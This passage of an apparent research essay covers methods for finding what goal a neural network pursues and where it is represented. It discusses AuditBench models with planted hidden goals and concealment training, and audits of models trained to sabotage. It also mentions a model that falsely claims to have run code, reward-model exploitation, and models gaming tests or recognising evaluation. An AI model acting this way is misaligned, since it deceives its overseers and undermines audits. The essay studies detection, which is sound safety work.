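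Kane and colleagues tried this method on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, although their own test prompts showed no sign of it. Updating 5 per cent of the weights in an adapter produced 64 per cent of the effect of updating them all. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in this model, the figure was zero. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first. The method also gives no evidence about where the network represents the behaviour, because it chooses the weights at random.

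### How good is the answer key?

Audits are scored against the goal researchers tried to plant, which may differ from what the model learned. Kane and colleagues checked 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to display its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed and six failed. One of the six was supposed to have a secret loyalty to Russia, so an auditor who found no such loyalty in it might be correct but marked wrong.

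Training can also plant behaviour that the researchers did not intend. In the data for AuditBench's stronger concealment training, an average of 11.2 per cent of examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Some models then learned to continue their answers with an imaginary reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this in a later check, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor who reported only the imaginary replies would have scored nothing, even though the report described the model correctly.

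Even a model's reliable behaviour may not reveal its goal. A model trained to favour Russia's interests might be trying to advance them, or it might be playing PRISM-4 as it understands that character. Both goals would lead to the same answers in most policy discussions, and the judge would accept the same guess for both. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test the model in situations that training did not cover, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Similarly, a model that exploits only the reward-model flaws it practised on may have learned separate habits. If it also exploits a flaw it has only read about, it is more likely to be pursuing a reward model's approval.

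A success rate also depends on how many answers are plausible. An agent that knew AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours could succeed 71 per cent of the time by naming ten at random, without sending the model a message. The real agent did not have the list, but every model it examined had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report one in a model that had none.

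In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

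### What a test of location would need

An auditor can win any of these games without knowing where the goal is. Text completion, the most successful tool in AuditBench, gives no information about location. When a tool reads activations, the researchers usually choose the layer in advance, so success shows that the information is readable there but not that the goal is stored there. Researchers who plant a behaviour with an adapter know which weights changed but, as with the corridor agent's two biases, not which of those weights hold the goal.

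*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a case where a prompt cue's influence on a model's answers was much easier to detect than to locate inside the network. A monitor could detect the influence even from the final answer alone, but seven activation-patching tests failed to trace it to a compact site. Either no such site exists or the tests could not find it.

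To benchmark methods for locating goals, researchers would have to plant each goal in a part of the network they choose. They can do this with gradient routing or small adapters, although some of what the model learns may end up in other parts. They would therefore need to check that removing the chosen part stops the model from pursuing the goal but leaves its other abilities intact.

Researchers who plant goals would also need to vary each goal's content and location independently. Suppose they plant each of four goals in each of four places, which makes 16 models. An auditor who always identifies the goal but guesses its location would score 100 per cent on content and, on average, 25 per cent on location. If each goal were always in the same place, the auditor could learn which place went with which goal and score 100 per cent on both without being able to find a location.

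The scoring would have to penalise answers that name large parts of the network, since an auditor who names the whole network is never wrong. Some models should contain decoys, such as the dormant pathways that Liu and Chen planted, and others should contain no planted goal. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses a control with nothing planted in a different sort of audit, which looks for combinations of personal characteristics that affect a language model's answers. Its benchmark includes some data sets with planted effects and some without, so any effect a method reports in the second group is a false alarm.

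Confining a goal to one part of the network might leave traces, and a method could score well by detecting those instead of the goal. This would be easier to notice if researchers confined the goal in several ways, keeping the behaviour equally strong in each. The benchmark would still test only goals that researchers had added. Goals that a model acquired in its original training, when nothing confined them, could be spread much more widely, so a method that found every planted goal might miss them.

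## Which combinations of evidence identify a goal and its location

No single kind of evidence reliably identifies both what a network's goal is and where the network represents it. The network's choices mostly narrow down what the goal is, and interventions on its activations mostly narrow down where it is represented, so a researcher who wants to know both has to combine them. Economists faced a similar problem when they began adding brain scans to data on people's choices, and they worked out when the scans can help.

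### When internal measurements help

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economists have no use for brain data. In their view, if two models of a person predict different choices, choice data can decide between them, and if they predict the same choices, an economist has no reason to care which is right. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, accept that any use of brain data must pass this test. But they reply that an economist has a huge number of models to consider, each of which may hold in some environments and not others, and that data on how a choice comes about can guide her search. The reply is stronger for neural networks, because a developer cannot observe a model's choices in every situation that matters, and she may want to change its goal as well as predict its behaviour.

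Suppose a shopper picks tea over coffee from one menu and coffee over tea from another. Her taste may have changed, or she may not have noticed the tea on the second menu. Any record of final choices fits a model in which she has fixed tastes but misses some options. Caplin and Dean therefore propose recording which option she would take at each moment while she is deciding. If she switches from coffee to tea, she knew about the coffee and preferred the tea. The model can now be tested, because it rules out her switching from tea to coffee on another menu. Similarly, an agent that walks past a coin may be indifferent to coins or may not have detected this one.

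The general condition is in Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Let a be a record of choices, n a record of internal measurements, and S a structure, which here includes the link between internal quantities and measurements. Then

P(a, n | S) = P(a | S) × P(n | a, S).

If two structures predict the same choices, internal measurements can separate them only if the structures imply different internal signals for those choices. Zhu also requires the researcher to restrict the link in advance, measure at the right time, and compare the structures in one environment where the internal quantities vary.

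Zhu applies this to teenagers who start smoking. One theory is that they weigh the future consequences and act on stable preferences. Another is that cues such as the sight of a cigarette distort their choices. Both theories fit the same pattern of uptake, response to announced price rises and stated wish to stop. But they imply different prediction-error signals in the brain, which reflect the difference between how rewarding an event is and how rewarding the person expected it to be, so brain data could in principle separate them. Zhu concludes that the data do not yet do so, because the existing studies of adolescents don't share an environment or a link fixed in advance.

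In the corridor, a researcher who reads activations during training can sort the six structures into three pairs by location, but cannot tell the coin-seeker from the right-goer in each pair, however many training runs they read. When the coin is on the left, all six structures have different activations, so reading them reveals both the goal's content and its location without any intervention.

### Restricting the link between signal and goal

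That result depends on knowing that each activation is the unit's share of the goal. Suppose instead that both units always have activation c and the agent uses only one of them. It might go right with probability (1 + h1)/2 or with probability (1 + h2)/2. These two agents make the same choices and have the same activations wherever the coin is, so reading activations can't show which unit is in control. Copying unit 1's activation from a coin-left run into a coin-right run can, because it turns round only the agent that uses unit 1. (In an agent this small the researcher could look up the outgoing weights, but in a large network each unit affects the output by a great many routes.)

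A researcher can read every activation in a neural network exactly, but she still has to know what the activations represent. Zhu's claim that the problem of measurement has no counterpart in artificial systems is therefore true only of noise. How much the researcher learns depends on which functions from values to activations she allows. Suppose one hypothesis is that an agent values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, another is that it values them at 0, 1 and 10, and the activations she measures for them are 0, 1 and 2. If the function must be linear, only the first hypothesis fits. If it can be any increasing function, the second fits too, because the function can map 10 to 2.

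The same limit applies to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many neuroscientists believe signals prediction errors. In *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, Caplin and Dean show that under the basic version of this hypothesis, we can infer from dopamine how rewards rank but not how much they differ. Measuring the differences requires the stronger assumption that the response depends only on experienced reward minus expected reward. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues is the extreme case for networks. If the link between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm can be fitted to every network that performs the task.

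Assuming a very specific link causes a different problem. Neuroscientists often assume that reward is proportional to money and that people form expectations by a particular learning rule. Caplin and Dean (2008) point out in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* that if brain activity then fails to match the predicted signal, the hypothesis about dopamine may be right and the assumed learning rule wrong. A match can be just as hard to interpret. They simulated one published experiment and found that the reward and the prediction errors under two learning rules followed almost the same path, so a brain region that tracked only the money would have correlated with all three.

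Their alternative is to state what any prediction-error signal must do, without saying how rewarding anything is. A person receives a prize from a lottery with known odds, and the response must obey three rules:

- If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can produce both.
- If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both can produce.
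- Every prize that was certain in advance produces the same response.

When there are only two prizes, data that obey these rules always fit some version of the hypothesis, and the rules also exclude its rivals. Suppose prize A has a 1 per cent chance in one lottery and a 99 per cent chance in another, and prize B is the only alternative in both. A signal of surprise alone would respond more to A than to B in the first lottery and more to B than to A in the second, which breaks the first rule. A signal of reward alone would respond more to the better prize even when the outcome was certain, which breaks the last rule.

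A researcher could write similar rules for a goal signal before deciding how a network encodes it. The signal should change when an instruction names a different target, stay the same when the target moves, and redirect the agent in every layout when copied into another run. The channels that tracked the cheese in the maze agent would break the second rule because their activations changed with the cheese's position.

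### How many interventions hidden variables require

A goal represented jointly by many units is a hidden variable, because no single activation equals it. Causal representation learning is the study of when researchers can recover such variables and their causal relations from data. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) considered hidden variables that each depend linearly on other hidden variables and on independent noise. The researcher sees only a fixed linear mixture of them.

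A simplified version of their example shows why interventions are necessary. Let R be the request a model receives and A its aim, with A = R + u, where u stands for everything else that influences the aim. The researcher sees two activations:

x1 = A, x2 = A + R.

On a rival account, the aim is A′ = u and has nothing to do with the request, but the activations mix the two differently:

x1 = A′ + R, x2 = A′ + 2R.

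Both accounts give x1 = R + u and x2 = 2R + u, however she varies the requests. They differ if she replaces the aim with a random value v that is independent of its usual causes. Then x1 becomes v on the original account and v + R on the rival account, so it still varies with the request only on the rival account.

A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but still lets it vary. Squires and colleagues proved that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the variables, their causal relations and the mixture, and that fewer are not always enough. For ten hidden variables, the researcher needs eleven data sets, ten with interventions and one without. Without any interventions, an account in which the hidden variables are unrelated always fits equally well. Soft interventions change how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence.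 They show which variables are upstream of which, but not which links are direct.

The researcher doesn't have to know which variable each intervention changes. Each intervention alters only one of the hidden equations, so the matrices that summarise how the observed variables vary together with and without it differ in a simple way. Their difference has rank 1 if the altered variable has no hidden causes and rank 2 if it has some. The method of Squires and colleagues finds the variables without hidden causes first, then works outwards to the others.

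The answer is unique except for the order of the variables, which is arbitrary within the limits set by their causal relations, and their scale, which is a convention. The theorem can therefore establish that a hidden variable has certain causes and effects, but not that it is a goal. The researcher has to determine that from how the variable behaves, for example by checking it against rules like those for a goal signal.

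Identifiability also doesn't determine how much data a good estimate needs. In simulations by Squires and colleagues with five hidden and ten observed variables, errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They used between one million and 100 million samples when they based the simulated system on measurements from lung cancer cells, where the relations were weaker.

### Which conditions hold in a language model

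Sufficient data is the easiest condition to meet, because a researcher can run a model as often as her budget allows. She can also run the same prompt twice with one change. Squires and colleagues worked with unpaired data because it is more realistic in biology, but for a language model, pairs are easy to produce and more informative. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If their assumptions hold, these autoencoders recover every concept that varied, up to order and scale. A researcher interested in one aim would then only need to vary that aim, rather than everything the model represents. The method can't find a disposition that is the same for every prompt.

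A greater difficulty is that Squires and colleagues assume there are no more hidden variables than observed ones. A language model can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving unrelated features almost perpendicular directions, as *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) explains. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the theorem to this case. One perfect intervention per hidden variable is still enough if the noise is not Gaussian, though the researcher then needs more detailed statistics than covariances.

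Linearity holds only partly in language models, because some representations are linear directions and others aren't, and the relations between representations pass through non-linear units. Squires and colleagues cite a result by Ahuja and others for polynomial rather than linear mixtures, but it requires interventions that fix each variable at a set value.

The hardest condition to meet is that each intervention changes only one hidden variable. Replacing "find the cheapest flight" with "find the fastest flight" may change the model's goal, but it may also change how the model represents the user and the urgency of the request. A researcher who edits the activations directly can change one direction at a time, but she has to know already which direction represents the goal, which is what she is trying to find out. Squires and colleagues suggest that biologists could select drugs that affect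 only one process in a cell, and they provide a statistical test for some consequences of this condition. A researcher could select changes to prompts in the same way.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) applies a method of this family to activations from a real language model. The method recovered the known hidden structure in artificial data of realistic size. In the language model's activations, it found patterns that people could interpret, but there was no known structure to compare them with.

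Even a correctly recovered variable may not control the network's behaviour, because these theorems concern how activations vary, not how the network uses them. For example, a language model might represent a story character's aim as clearly as its own. The researcher therefore still needs an intervention that changes behaviour.

### The corridor with all the evidence together

The table shows how adding evidence distinguishes the six structures in the corridor. Each row from the third onwards adds one experiment to the choices in the second row. Every row assumes that the agent is one of the six and follows the rule P(right) = (1 + h1 + h2)/2.

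| Evidence | What it separates | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with the coin on the right, as in training | Nothing | None |
| Choices with the coin on the left as well | The three coin-seekers from the three right-goers | None |
| + unit 1 copied from a coin-left run into a coin-right run | Each coin-seeker from the others; the right-goers stay together | Unit 1's new value acts only through its usual role |
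| + unit 1 set to zero | All six | The agent treats an unfamiliar zero as no contribution |
| + unit 1 copied from another version of the agent, trained to go left | All six | That version holds its goal in the same units |
| + both activations read in each run | All six | Each activation is that unit's share of the goal |

The assumption that the differently trained version holds its goal in the same units as the original can easily fail. If it holds, the left-going version has activations of (−1, 0), (0, −1) or (−1/2, −1/2), depending on whether the goal is in unit 1, in unit 2 or split equally between them. After the researcher copies unit 1 from this version, the original goes right with probability 0, 1 or 1/2, which reveals the location. But gradient descent lowered both biases by 1 wherever the old goal was, and so produced (0, −1), (−1, 0) or (−1/2, −1/2). Copying unit 1 from these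 versions gives a probability of 1/2 in all three cases. The researcher would conclude that each unit held half of the goal, which is wrong in two of the three cases.

### Clamping a direction after fine-tuning

In the invented flattery example, fine-tuning raised D, the activation along a suspected direction, from 0.2 to 0.7. It also raised Y, the share of flattering answers, from 0.10 to 0.60. The estimated effect of D on Y, 1.0, relies on the assumption that fine-tuning affected flattery only through D.

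To test this, the researcher clamps D in the fine-tuned model, holding it at 0.2 while the model answers. Suppose flattery, Y, is then 0.30. That is still 0.20 above its starting value even though D is back at its own starting value, so 0.20 of the change did not go through D. The other 0.30 went through D, and the effect is 0.30/0.5 = 0.6.

This calculation assumes that the two routes add up. She can check by clamping D at 0.7 in a neutral copy.

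| | D at 0.2 | D at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral copy | 0.10 | 0.40 if the routes add up |
| Flattering copy | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the neutral copy flatters in only 15 per cent of its answers with D at 0.7, the routes interact, because the effect of D is then 0.1 in the neutral copy and 0.6 in the flattering one. The direction would be part of what makes the fine-tuned model flatter people, but a poor explanation of flattery in the original model.

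The calculation also assumes that the clamp opens no unused pathway. Later components may compensate for the clamp and keep Y high, making the bypass look larger than it is in ordinary runs. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which investigates jealousy in language models, avoids strict removal for this reason. It strengthens a direction where the concept is weak and weakens it where the concept is strong. In the flattery example, the researcher could also clamp D halfway, at 0.45. If D has the same effect on Y at every level, Y should be 0.45. A sudden jump in Y between two nearby settings would suggest that a compensating pathway had become active. A steady change would make compensation less likely but would not rule it out, since compensation can also be gradual.

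She should also run each prompt through the neutral copy and use the value of D from that run, which is safer than giving every prompt the same D. The average of 0.2 may hide large differences between prompts, and a constant could put the model in a state that no prompt produces.

### Combinations for real models

A researcher studying a real model has no list of six structures. The next table shows what each kind of evidence can establish and the assumption it depends on most.

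| Evidence | Content | Location | Assumption doing the work | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score in training | Excludes goals that would have lost noticeable reward | Nothing | The reward was right, and rival goals would have scored differently | Count the training situations in which rivals act differently |
| Choices in redesigned situations | Separates the rivals that the design targets | Nothing | The list of rivals is complete, and the model doesn't respond to being tested | Add rivals; vary the signs of a test |
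| Fine-tuning on chosen data | What the data added | Where the addition is, if the researcher restricted which weights could change | The data act only through the part under study | Clamp or remove that part |
| Probe on activations | What information is present | Where a probe can read it | A simple link, fixed in advance | Random weights; unfamiliar tasks |
| Removal of a component | Little | What the behaviour depends on | No compensation, and no damage to other abilities | Partial removal; tests of other abilities |
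| Patching between two instructions | That the difference between the two aims passes through | A place that can redirect the model | The patch opens no unused pathway | Check for unnatural activity in later layers |
| Two instructions, patching, new layouts and removal | Which of the tested aims the state carries | A place that can redirect the model and that it uses | The assumptions for patching and removal | The tests for both |
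| Redesigned situations, and components swapped with a differently trained copy | A lasting disposition, among the rivals tested | Components that carry the difference between the copies | The copy holds its disposition in the same place | Swap in both directions; use several copies |

The combinations in the last two rows come closest to identifying both a goal's content and its location. One is the test outlined for the language model on a grid, which suits goals set by a prompt.

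The other combination applies to dispositions that are the same on every run, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty. Its evidence is weaker because the researcher needs a second model and has to assume the two are organised similarly.

The crucial assumption behind a sparse autoencoder is that its features are the units the network itself uses. Lin and Liu describe a test of this by Leask and others, who moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same data. About a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one. Steering a model with a feature can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not that another autoencoder would have found it.

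### What agreement between methods is worth

Agreement between two methods about where a goal is located is the strongest evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. Suppose each method flags a layer 90 per cent of the time when the goal is there and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. One positive result multiplies the odds that the goal is in that layer by 9. If the methods err independently, two positive results multiply the odds by 9 × 9 = 81.

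Now suppose most false alarms have a common cause, such as a representation that doesn't follow straight directions, and that this cause makes both methods give false alarms together 8 per cent of the time. If separate causes raise each method's false alarm rate to 10 per cent but rarely coincide, the joint rate stays at about 8 per cent. If the methods still detect real goals independently, two positive results multiply the odds by only about 0.81/0.08, or 10, so the second method adds almost nothing.

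Methods that look different often share an assumption. Linear probes, steering vectors and distributed alignment search all assume that the network represents a goal along straight directions in its activations. Activation patching and distributed alignment search both assume that a patch doesn't activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused. Behavioural tests may all depend on the model not recognising that it is being tested. If so, running more of them wouldn't answer that objection.

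Copying a component's value and removing the component are a better pair of experiments. In the three-unit network from the dispute over interpretability illusions, changing H1 and H2 together alters the output through a dormant connection. Setting both to zero in an ordinary run changes nothing, because H1 is disconnected and H2 is already zero, so the false result from copying doesn't appear when the units are removed. If both experiments show an effect, a dormant pathway of this kind can't explain both results. If only copying shows an effect, the component may still matter, because a backup may have replaced it when it was removed.

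Evidence from weights can also help, because tracing connections doesn't require putting the network into an unnatural state. In the box-pushing agent, Taufeeque and colleagues traced connections that start a path at each target square. An interpretation of weights can still be wrong, but not because a patch activated a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### Settling for an identified set

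For most models, an honest report will give a set of possible structures, each pairing a goal with a location. Listing the goals and locations separately would lose information about which pairs remain possible. Suppose a researcher who knows nothing yet about the corridor agent copies unit 1 from a coin-left run into a coin-right run, and the agent still goes right. Four structures remain: a coin-seeker with its goal in unit 2, and a right-goer with its goal in any of the three locations. Separate lists would still contain both goals and all three locations, as if the experiment had ruled nothing out. The full set shows that moving the coin might identify both the goal and its location, because if the agent follows the coin, its goal must be in unit 2.

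Knowing the set of possible structures is often enough to make a decision. If all the remaining structures make the agent go right, someone who wants it to go left can lower either bias by 2, and this will work wherever the goal is. Zhu makes a similar point about taxes on harmful products. If behaviour has already revealed the one number that determines the best tax, brain data can't change which tax is best. Likewise, if a developer's behavioural bounds exclude every dangerous action, the developer doesn't need to know where the goal is.

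The main objection is that the set may be too large to be useful. A goal that affects behaviour only after a rare trigger will stay in the set after most tests, and the researcher can't list goals that nobody has thought of. Stronger assumptions would produce a single answer, but the uncertainty would then be in the assumptions, where a reader is less likely to see it. The researcher can avoid this by reporting how the set shrinks as she adds each assumption. A developer who doubts that a fine-tuned copy keeps its goals in the same place as the original could then see which conclusions hold without that assumption.

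Evidence may be unable to settle some of the remaining questions. Zhu shows that neither choices nor brain data can determine which of a person's competing utilities should count as her welfare. When a network has several aims, as the maze agent did, experiments can show which one prevails in which situation, but whether to call one of them "the goal" depends on why we are asking.

The set of remaining candidates also helps the researcher choose her next experiment, because only some of the differences between them affect what she should do. Suppose a coding model's remaining candidate goals are software that works and tests that pass, and the state representing either one could be in any of three layers. She needs to see what the model does when a test is faulty before she decides whether to release it, but she needs to know the layer only if she wants to remove the state without damaging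 the model's other abilities.
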